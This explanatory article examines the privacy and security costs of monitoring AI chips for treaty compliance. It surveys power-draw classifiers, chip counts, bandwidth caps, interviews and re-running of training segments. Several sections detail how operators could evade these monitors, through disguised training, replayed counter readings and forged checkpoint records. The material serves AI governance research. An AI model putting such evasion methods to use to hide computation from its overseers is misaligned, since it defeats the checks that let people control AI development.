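# The privacy and security costs of monitoring AI compute

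## What compute monitoring is and what it can expose

Compute monitoring means watching the computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems to check whether the people who control them are following rules about AI. "Compute" is the field's word for processing capacity and, by extension, the chips that supply it. A treaty or national law might forbid training a model above a certain size, or require a developer to test a new model for its usefulness to weapons makers before releasing it widely. Checking compliance can put privacy and security at risk, because the same chips may handle medical questions, trade secrets and military plans, and a device that inspects a computer may also give an intruder a way in.

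No treaty provides for checks of this kind, but the idea became more politically realistic in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They wanted the ability to brake, not a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists the aims as shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump announced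 "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders also reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but it is not in any written statement, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has much reason to rely on such promises unless it can check them.

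### Why chips

To monitor AI, governments could probably account for chips with less intrusion than for electricity or algorithms, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND and others. Electricity has so many uses that accounting for it would capture a great deal of activity unrelated to AI. An algorithm takes up almost no physical space, so finding one requires a very close search.

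An AI chip is a processor suited to training or running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of sixteen H100s, a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, at about $500,000. Developers of the most advanced models need thousands of such chips. Inspectors can count the chips, and because few firms make them, a government can track new ones from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training job over many sites, which lets them use several modest buildings instead of one enormous one.

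However, Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from ordinary ones, so they measure the total capacity of a group of chips instead.

### The basic terms

Training sets the numbers inside a model, called its weights. For example, a developer might run a vast collection of text through a model and adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other chips without repeating the training. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. A workload is any training or inference job that a set of chips carries out.

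One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, which can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second on numbers in a common 16-bit format; a chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. A limit on training can work as a limit on large groups of chips because a single H100 at full speed would take about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A thousand of them would take twelve days, or a little over three weeks at half speed, which is closer to how they perform in practice.

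The prover is the party that must show it is complying, and the verifier is the party that checks. In a treaty between the United States and China, each government would be the prover for data centres on its own soil and the verifier for those on the other's. A declared workload is a job that the prover has reported, such as "these 4,000 chips spent March training this model". The report need not reveal the job's contents, since the prover can hand over an encrypted record that only an agreed program may open.

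### Two measures

Verification strength is the chance that the verifier detects a violation of a given size in time to act on it. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s and the verifier can account for their use to within 5 per cent. The unaccounted capacity, equal to 500 chips, could be used for anything, and at half speed it could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 47 days. This method would work well against a company that diverted half its data centre, but it would miss one that used only 500 chips and took seven weeks to perform the same 10^24 FLOP.

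False alarms matter too, because someone has to resolve them. Baker and colleagues list focused investigations and demands for more intrusive checks on the suspicious part among the possible responses to an ambiguous finding. A method that raises many false alarms can therefore end up exposing more information than a more accurate one.

Intrusiveness is what the verifier, or anyone who subverts the verifier's tools, can learn or do beyond establishing compliance. The definition covers people who subvert the tools because even an honest verifier's tools may be poorly secured. Learning and doing are different harms, and a method can be mild in one respect and severe in the other.

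Disclosure is the more familiar of the two. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, provers would declare their weights, code, and training and usage data, which is nearly all the information an AI company has. The scheme would protect this information by keeping it in a sealed system that releases very little. A model with 100 billion weights fills about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the verdict "compliant" or "not compliant" takes one bit. Real methods release an amount between those two.

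A verifier can also gain control over chips without learning any secrets, which makes this risk easier to overlook than a leak. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with system software approved by some authority, normally the company that sells the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chosen verifier might take over this role where one side distrusts the seller. The verifier would then have a say in what software every such chip may run. Other proposed devices would enforce rules as well as check compliance, by blocking forbidden work. The same researchers recommend caution with such tools, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

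### Who bears the cost

AI chips process personal information. During inference, they handle people's questions to chatbots, and training sets contain personal details that people never meant to share with a foreign inspector. Verifiers may also want to interview engineers. Baker and colleagues mention improved lie detection as a possible aid but warn that it is open to abuse.

Companies could lose their model weights and the methods that produced them. A rival who obtained both would get for free what can cost the owner billions of dollars to build.

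Monitoring could expose states' military and intelligence secrets. Even a bare list of data centres has some value to an enemy choosing targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. That seems a fair reply about locations, but an enemy would learn far less from a building's location than from the work its computers are doing.

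The last group is everyone who relies on the chips being secure. A hospital or a bank may use the same model of chip as an AI laboratory. If the makers built a monitoring feature into every chip of that model and somebody found a flaw in it, the hospital and the bank would be exposed too, despite having no part in the agreement. Nobody is likely to represent them when governments negotiate, so the risk to them is the one a treaty could most easily leave out.

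### The six-layer framework

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to confirm both that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and that no large undeclared uses exist. A declaration may be false, or it may truthfully describe something forbidden. An undeclared use may take place in a data centre that the verifier knows about or in a hidden one. For known sites, the main tool is compute accounting, which means adding up the verified use of all known chips to show that too little capacity is left for a violation.

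A cheater will choose whichever of the four problems the verifier handles worst, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. The researchers therefore propose six "layers", each of which could in principle deal with all four problems by itself.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Main difficulty, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Security functions inside the chip that record what it does | One side may distrust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
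| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments, with repeats of declared work on other chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate secure clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
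| Interviews | Questioning of staff | Depends on how well accomplices can lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Adding layers of monitoring improves detection but also raises the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and a 5 per cent chance of leaking something serious, and that the layers fail independently. Three layers together would have an 87.5 per cent chance of catching a violation and about a 14 per cent chance of a serious leak. Whether the better detection justifies the added risk depends on the real probabilities, which nobody has measured for most layers.

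The network taps and the analog sensors are also only partly independent. To examine sensitive material, both would probably need a trusted cluster, a small data centre that the two sides accept as secure. If the two sides could not agree on one, both layers would be less effective.

The paper rests on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been through formal peer review. It offers a plausible answer to every obstacle it identifies, but most of these answers are designs rather than tested equipment. The paper predicts that a determined state could get around the three hardware layers until much more research is done, whereas the three layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Scher and Thiergart conclude that where the ideal technology is missing, more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take its place.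 A hurried agreement would therefore probably be more intrusive than one that governments had spent years preparing for.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The other proposal has a narrower aim and much stricter rules. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition and could each veto the decisions of its technical body.

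The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. The ban would start at 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower a run's count by changing the number format. These limits are low enough that it would already be illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, which used 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

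To find existing chips, governments would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-use data, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. Groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be kept in monitored facilities. Inspectors there would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that fewer inspections would be needed later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that governments could misuse some of these powers, but they consider the alternative worse.

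Methods that suit one of these proposals may not suit the other. Baker and colleagues consider only workloads that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is five times the threshold for MIRI's ban and about 500 times the level at which its monitoring begins. Enforcing MIRI's limits would require much more sensitive monitoring, which generally reveals more information.

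The limits might also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, barely above the level where monitoring starts. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. To prevent this, the draft would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments would check compliance partly by interviewing them and gathering intelligence.

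## Cameras, chip counts, power meters and interviews

Inspectors can check a lot about a data centre without reading its code or data. Suppose an operator declares that a site has 10,000 H100s and uses them only for inference. Inspectors could count and seal the chips, point cameras at them, meter electricity and network traffic, and interview staff. Each step rules out some ways of cheating but also reveals something about the site.

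### Counting and guarding the chips

The operator first reports how many chips it has, which models they are and where it keeps them. Inspectors then visit and compare the chips' identification numbers with the register. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 500 of 10,000 registered chips were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 50 were missing, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, so the right sample size depends on the smallest diversion the agreement requires inspectors to detect.

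A chip count is accurate only for the day of the visit. To cover the time between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-evident seals, cameras inside the building and joint monitoring of every entrance used for equipment, an arrangement with precedent in nuclear arms control. They think data centres' existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could watch the feeds. They estimate that inspectors could start counting chips within a year and monitoring the entrances within two.

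Together these measures can show that the chips are still in place and that nobody has opened or rewired them. They can't show what the chips compute, because a rack training a model looks the same on camera as a rack answering questions. They also can't find chips that were never entered in the register. This is a bigger problem for the millions of chips that already exist than for new advanced chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of the existing chips.

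Counting the chips reveals the site's total capacity. Cameras could also record the faces, screens and working habits of the staff, which is one reason to aim them only at the chips, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. Each camera is a computer inside a building the operator has tried to keep outsiders out of, and an intruder who took one over would see whatever the inspectors see through it.

### Electricity at the chip

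Inspectors need another signal to tell training from inference, and researchers have studied power draw the most. During inference, data passes forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded five-second stretches while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and while it handled 25 workloads unrelated to AI. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. It separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not among its training examples.

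That figure applies to an honest operator, so Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to fool the classifier. They tested four disguises: splitting up the weight update, slowing the training down, mixing it with decoy inference, and combining decoy inference with LoRA, a light form of training that changes only a small fraction of the model. After learning from other disguises, the classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training in the first three cases. It caught between 48 and 88 per cent of the LoRA training mixed with decoys. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent compared with ordinary full training of the same model. The results are encouraging, but they come from a single chip. Covering the example site would take 10,000 probes and probably inspectors stationed there permanently.

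Nvidia's chips also keep counters of their own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic, which software can read without slowing the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings from nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the latest data-centre hardware. Their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time about whether a chip was training, and it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the non-training samples.

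Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. Its accuracy averaged about 92 per cent on types of disguise it had not been trained on. In the hardest test, the cheat had a stolen copy of the classifier and could pause training whenever the copy's output showed a risk of detection. Detection rates for new disguises of this kind ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6 per cent or better, partly because the chips have to exchange data in patterns that are hard to hide.

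However, the counters can be trusted only if the software that reads them can be trusted, and in a treaty the prover controls that software. The prover could replay readings from an old inference job while the chips train something new. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs tamper-resistant hardware to work against the owner of the chips. The method is closer to being useful for a cloud company checking on a tenant, because the tenant can't alter the machine itself.

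Both classifiers learn from examples of cheating, so they do worse on tricks that nobody has thought of. To avoid this problem, Scher and Thiergart proposed that an inspector look at the code once, confirm that the chips are doing permitted work, and record their power draw at the same time. From then on, the inspector would see only the power draw and compare it with the recording.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on one H200 with a very small language model. The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. A single false alarm is weak evidence of the true rate, but at that rate monitors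 on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. The verifier would need a much stricter rule or some way to pool the readings.

The method's weak point is the original recording of permitted work, which is used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of permitted work, the check missed all of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarms that would have revealed the fault. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know exactly what the chips were doing during the recording, which probably means reading the code. The method would then involve one very intrusive visit, followed by less intrusive monitoring. Kimpson did not test a cheat who adapts to the detector and might evade it better than the five disguises did.

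### Electricity at the building

Putting one meter on the building's main supply would be much simpler than clamping a probe to every chip. The meter's readings could help distinguish training from inference. In most large training runs, all the chips compute at once and then pause to exchange results, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern, because users' requests arrive at random and the mix of work keeps changing.

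The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts as chips overheat or slow down, and someone hiding a run can make it drift on purpose. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a sonar technique that follows a tone as its frequency changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 per cent false alarm rate. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough.

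They also simulated eight ways to hide training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step worked well. It hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a verifier who watched for a whole day would catch at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, the irregular steps required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result, so a run that should take 30 days would take between 58 and 110.

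None of this evidence comes from a real data centre. The main job in the simulation used 90 per cent of the power for AI work, so the results are little guide to whether the detector would pick up a small training run hidden beside a large permitted one. Other machinery that cycles at a similar rate can also set off the detector.

Enforcing a limit on computation also requires knowing how much work the chips did. Power is a poor guide to this because the energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. If an honest job could plausibly use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, a dishonest operator can do it with 80 and use the other 20 for hidden work, and the meter will show a plausible 100.

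Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster format. It may be that no real schedule could reach that worst case, but one designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. With extra restrictions and powers, including re-running the declared work, the verifier could shrink the margin to 5.9 per cent. If these figures carried over to the example site, the meter alone could miss the work of 4,100 chips, and the full set of checks could miss the work of 590.

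Nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, so a thermal camera mostly shows the same thing as a power meter, with a delay. It could still be a useful cross-check if the verifier suspected that somebody had tampered with the meter or brought in a second power supply.

### Timing and memory tests

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor its host computer. The verifier therefore sends the chip a task and measures how long it takes, which is longer if the chip is busy, instead of reading counters. The researchers tried number puzzles that the chip solves by brute force, long chains of calculation that can't be split up, and large matrix multiplications, which are the core of AI work. On an Nvidia T4 and an H100, the delays were longer when the chip was also running a larger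 language model.

Researchers have also built a memory test in which the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late.

These tests measure how busy a chip is, but inspectors enforcing a treaty would need to know more than that, because inference keeps a chip busy too. Monfared and colleagues had a dishonest operator in mind, but most of their experiments measured delays from ordinary language models, not from an operator determined to beat the tests. They give no rates of false alarms or missed cases and call their measurements heuristic.

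The tests also burden legitimate users more than a power meter does. The continuous puzzles use electricity and slow down the user's own work. The memory test barely affects speed, but it would leave only 20 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for the user's model. The design also raises a security concern, because the verifier's messages pass from the network almost directly into the chip's memory. The operator would have to make sure that nobody else could use that route.

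### What the readings give away

The five methods for identifying or detecting work on chips differ enormously in how often they take a reading:

| Study | Signal | Readings per second | Tested on | Tested against deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cable | 10 million | One H200 | Yes, four disguises |
| Kimpson | Current in the chip's power cable | About 200,000 | One H200 | Yes, five disguises and a corrupted recording, but no adaptive cheat |
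| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of the building | 2 or more | Simulation only | Yes, eight simulated strategies |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters | 1 | Nine Nvidia models | Yes, 20 types of disguise, but with honest counters |
| Monfared and colleagues | Time taken to answer a task | Varies with the test | T4 and H100 | Only to a limited extent |

A rival who saw even the slowest meter's readings of a building's power use would know when a company began and finished a large training run, and could guess when to expect a new model. The rhythm of the power use depends on the model's size and how the operator has divided it among the chips, according to Kimpson and colleagues, so it may also give hints about the model's design.

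Rahman and Tajdari call their counters privacy-preserving because the readings contain no weights, training data or user text, but an expert might still be able to infer sensitive information from them. They cite earlier work in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover model weights, and others that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of which parts of a model were active. These attacks relied on different equipment and signals, and most probably needed far more detail than one reading a second. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second at the power cable would be much more useful to a spy.

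The verifier may not need that much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. The building meter needs only two readings a second. An agreement could therefore specify a slow meter and let the prover's engineers confirm that it can't take readings any faster. This would protect secrets without anyone having to trust the verifier's promises.

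### Limiting the traffic between chips

A meter on the network cables can count the data passing through without copying it. The volume shows roughly how many people are using a service and when, which a company might prefer to keep private. Scher and Thiergart consider capping the traffic more promising than measuring it.

The cap would work because training needs far more communication than inference. In the usual method, groups of chips train on different batches of data and must combine their corrections to the weights after every step. The corrections take up as much space as the model, or 200 gigabytes for one with 100 billion weights. Sending one set over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about 27 minutes, while a whole training step normally takes a second or so. A long chatbot answer takes up a few kilobytes, so the same connection could carry tens of thousands of them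 every second.

In Scher and Thiergart's example, the operator would divide its chips into pods of 128, for a total of about 78 pods. Chips inside a pod could communicate at full speed, but the pod's connection to the outside would be just fast enough for text. Inspectors would check the network equipment, and cameras would confirm that nobody added a cable. This would require neither access to the code nor new types of chip. Scher and Thiergart think this cap on bandwidth may be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. It might also improve security a little, because a thief would need longer to copy a model's weights out of the pod.

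The cap would work well against training runs that need thousands of chips, but it would do little to enforce limits as low as those in the MIRI draft, because a pod can still train a model by itself. At half speed, 128 H100s would take about six months to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft would ban training, and less than two days to reach 10^22, where its monitoring begins. The cap could also become much less effective if developers learned to combine corrections once a day instead of once a second, since a 27-minute transfer would then hardly matter.

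The cap would deprive legitimate users of some services. Images and especially video take up far more bandwidth than text, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a strict limit might allow only text. The cap would also make lawful training on more than 128 chips impractical, including scientific work unrelated to the models the agreement is about. The operator could ask to leave some chips uncapped, but inspectors would then need another way to check those chips, probably a more intrusive one.

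### Satellites and electricity records

Cameras, chip counts, power meters and interviews all require the operator to let somebody in. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much access they need and calls those that need little or none "national technical means". Satellites, the familiar example, can show the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants without anyone installing a device inside the building.

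They work best on very large sites. Scher and Thiergart, who prefer to track chips, suggest that looking for secret data centres might still work if the agreement covered only those with more than 50,000 AI chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 50,000 chips draw about 50 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A grid operator would notice a new customer of that size. The example site would draw about 10 megawatts, which is easier to pass off as a factory. The MIRI draft requires monitoring above 16 H100s, which would draw about 16 kilowatts and not stand out among ordinary businesses.

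Satellite images can't reliably distinguish AI data centres from other data centres or industrial buildings, although the cooling equipment may reveal which ones they are. Baker and colleagues treat such images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification. The images reveal little about what happens inside a declared site. A search of electricity records, by contrast, would have to cover every large customer on the grid to find the suspicious ones. Most of those customers would have nothing to do with AI, and their records could show when their factories were busy.

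### Interviews and whistleblowers

The engineers at the example site would know whether its "inference" chips were training a model. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. The same programmes could cover almost any rule, including rules about chip factories or the testing of models.

The chance that somebody speaks up grows with the number of people who know. If each insider had a 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 18 per cent with ten insiders and 64 per cent with fifty. These figures hold only if people decide independently. A government that picked loyal staff and threatened their families could bring both figures close to zero.

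For this reason, a whistleblower programme needs to protect whistleblowers from their own state. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping such programmes narrow in scope and out of the public eye. This would also limit the damage to the company, because a report made only to the verifier and only about a suspected violation exposes much less than a leak to the press. But a secret channel makes it harder for an innocent company to answer a false accusation, and the accusation could lead to a more intrusive inspection.

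Interviews put more pressure on individuals. An engineer knows the company's methods as well as its compliance record, and an interviewer from a rival country could easily steer the conversation from compliance to those methods. The engineer may be punished at home for revealing too much, but holding back may make the other country suspicious.

Baker and colleagues fear that governments could abuse lie detection, but it would harm innocent people even if used honestly. If a test that is right 90 per cent of the time were given to 1,000 employees, ten of whom knew about a violation, it would correctly flag nine of the ten but also wrongly flag 99 people who had told the truth. A government with such a test could also use it to question citizens about their politics or religion, and an agreement on AI would have given it a respectable reason to develop the test.

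Scher and Thiergart also consider tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI or chipmaking, to confirm that none has joined a secret project. They believe governments could start within a year. A secret project would be hard to run without such people, so the method may well work. However, it would put people under surveillance because of their skills, without evidence of wrongdoing, and an expert who left the field might stay on the list for years.

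## Re-running declared workloads

A verifier who doubts an operator's account of a training run can repeat part of the run. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent sixty days training one model. The verifier could take the model saved on day 20, repeat the next few minutes of training on other chips, and check whether the result matches the operator's records. The verifier would learn much more from a match than from a camera or a power meter. But somebody first has to hand over the model, the training program and the data, which makes this one of the most invasive ways to check a data centre.

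### From the record to the comparison

The method grew out of research on "proof-of-learning", the problem of showing that you did the work of training a model. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) turned the idea into a system for enforcing rules on large training runs. Baker and colleagues extended it to inference and scientific computing.

During training, the operator saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights, every few minutes and records which data the model saw since the last one. In Shavit's design, the chips also occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The operator must then show which declared run produced each snapshot, so it can't leave a run out of its records.

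The operator declares the run by sending the verifier a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains. After that, the operator can no longer swap in a different version of a file.

The verifier repeats some segments of the training run, where a segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. It has to choose them at random and after the operator's declaration, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could run those segments honestly and fabricate the rest.

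For each chosen segment, the operator supplies the starting checkpoint, the code and the data. The verifier confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the work on other chips and compares the result with the next recorded checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly, even if the operator is honest, so the verifier accepts any difference below an agreed tolerance.

Inference is easier to divide up because each request is mostly independent of the others. The verifier can pick a random sample of users' requests and check that the declared model gives the recorded answers. Baker and colleagues suggest the same approach for non-AI work, such as repeating part of a physics simulation from one saved state to the next, or re-testing a few of the molecules in a drug search.

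### How much the verifier has to repeat

Suppose the records divide the sixty-day run into 10,000 segments of about nine minutes each, and 1 per cent of them are false. If N is the number of segments, K the number of false ones and n the number that the verifier repeats, the chance of missing every false segment is approximately

(1 − n/N)^K

For a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, so the verifier must repeat a share of the segments equal to

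n/N = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

With 100 false segments, that comes to 2.95 per cent, or 295 segments. If only 0.1 per cent of the segments are false, K is 10 and the share rises to about 26 per cent, or 2,590 segments. Shavit's own formula is for sampling chips and treats every draw as independent, as if the verifier might pick the same item twice. It would give about 30 per cent instead of 26.

When the sample is a small part of the whole, the number of re-runs needed is roughly three divided by the false share and hardly depends on the number of segments. The operator could therefore greatly reduce the verifier's work by saving checkpoints more often. With 100,000 segments of less than a minute, the verifier would still need only about 300 re-runs to catch a 1 per cent fraud, but each would take a tenth as long.

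The difference matters because re-running takes a lot of compute. One nine-minute segment used 10,000 chips, so re-running it would occupy a 500-chip cluster for almost three hours. Checking 295 such segments would take 35 days, and checking 2,590 would take about ten months. With the shorter segments, the same cluster could check 295 in four days and 2,590 in 35 days.

Whether it is enough to catch frauds as small as 1 per cent depends on the agreement. At half speed, the whole run performs about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so 1 per cent of it is about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than the MIRI draft would ban but well above the 10^22 FLOP at which its monitoring begins. Even 0.1 per cent of the run would exceed the monitoring threshold.

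All these figures assume that repeating a false segment always exposes it. If repetition exposed it only half the time, the verifier would have to repeat twice as many segments, or 5.9 per cent of them in the first case and 52 per cent in the second. The figures also assume that the operator has no hidden chips. An operator with hidden chips could run the declared job honestly at the declared site and the forbidden one elsewhere, and the verifier could repeat all 10,000 segments without finding anything wrong.

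### Forged records

Repeating a segment shows that the declared program turns one checkpoint into the next, but not that the operator's chips ever ran that program. An operator might be able to invent a history that passes the check but takes much less work than real training, and then use the chips for something else. Choi and colleagues, whose 2023 work Baker and colleagues build on, concluded that the verifier has to establish both that the declared work gives the declared result and that the operator could not in practice have produced the records any other way.

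Someone could forge a record by joining the records of two different runs and presenting them as one. Every segment would be genuine except the one at the join. Random sampling is nearly useless against this, because if one segment in 10,000 is false, the verifier has to repeat 95 per cent of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Measuring how much the weights change in every segment works better and takes little compute. Weights normally change a little at a time, so a sudden jump between two checkpoints reveals the join.

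An operator might also make up training data that pushes the weights towards values it has already chosen. To prevent this, the verifier can require training to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, since data arranged to produce particular weights won't produce them once shuffled. The verifier can also test whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data that the model was supposedly trained on just before. If it hasn't, the model probably wasn't trained on that data.

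The shuffling fails when the data don't exist in advance. In some reinforcement learning, for example, the model learns from its own scored attempts at a task, and nobody can shuffle those attempts before the model makes them. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the operator generated such data. That is harder than checking a shuffle, but reinforcement learning is too important to today's developers for an agreement to leave it out.

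The program itself can be dishonest too. A file labelled "training data" might contain finished weights, and a program labelled "training" might simply copy them into the model. A re-run would reproduce the result perfectly. Baker and colleagues would therefore require operators to submit training code in separate pieces that fit a standard form:

new weights = old weights + u(g₁, g₂, …, gᵢ)

Each g is a gradient, which describes how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors on a batch of data, and u is the rule that computes an update from the gradients so far. The verifier can recalculate the gradients with its own program. It can also limit the code for u to, for example, 10,000 characters, which is too few to contain a 200-gigabyte model. The operator still has some freedom in how it defines errors, so the verifier would have to examine that definition most closely.

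Baker and colleagues don't know which combination of tests would be enough, and researchers have tried the tests only in limited experiments. It is encouraging that a forger would have to get past many tests at once. But nobody has proved that this is impossible, and a government with a lot to gain would have years to look for a way.

### Accounting for the other chips

Re-running a declared job confirms that it is real, but doesn't show that it kept all the chips busy. An operator could declare one genuine job and leave out the rest, so the verifier also needs compute accounting. Accounting in turn depends on re-runs, because the operator could otherwise fill its accounts with fictional jobs.

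The simplest form of accounting assumes that the operator used its chips efficiently. The verifier works out how many chip-hours the declared job should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. In the example, 10,000 chips running for sixty days provide 14.4 million chip-hours. The declared run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP uses all of them at 50 per cent utilisation.

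The verifier has to guess the utilisation. If the operator's engineers have secretly reached 55 per cent, they can finish the declared run with 9 per cent of the chip-hours to spare, equivalent to 909 spare chips for sixty days. Those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a run that the MIRI draft would ban outright. If an honest operator manages only 40 per cent, its accounts will fall short by the equivalent of 2,000 chips, and it will look as if it is cheating.

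Baker and colleagues say that utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the job, although about 50 per cent is common in large training runs. The verifier could narrow the range by modelling the job in detail, or help a slow operator speed up. Helping the operator would make the accounts easier to balance, but it would also teach a rival to get more out of its chips. The researchers think compensation could soften that objection, and that the gains would be limited anyway.

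The alternatives rely on physical measurements. The verifier can roughly estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, or check that the chips' power and network use follow the pattern expected of the declared job. However, a cheater might find a way to run the declared job in fewer chip-hours without changing that pattern.

Operators can also declare more computation than they performed, by listing nearly the same job twice or by adding calculations that contribute nothing to the result and then skipping them. A verifier can look for duplicates fairly easily. Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations harder to catch, because someone has to understand the code well enough to recognize them.

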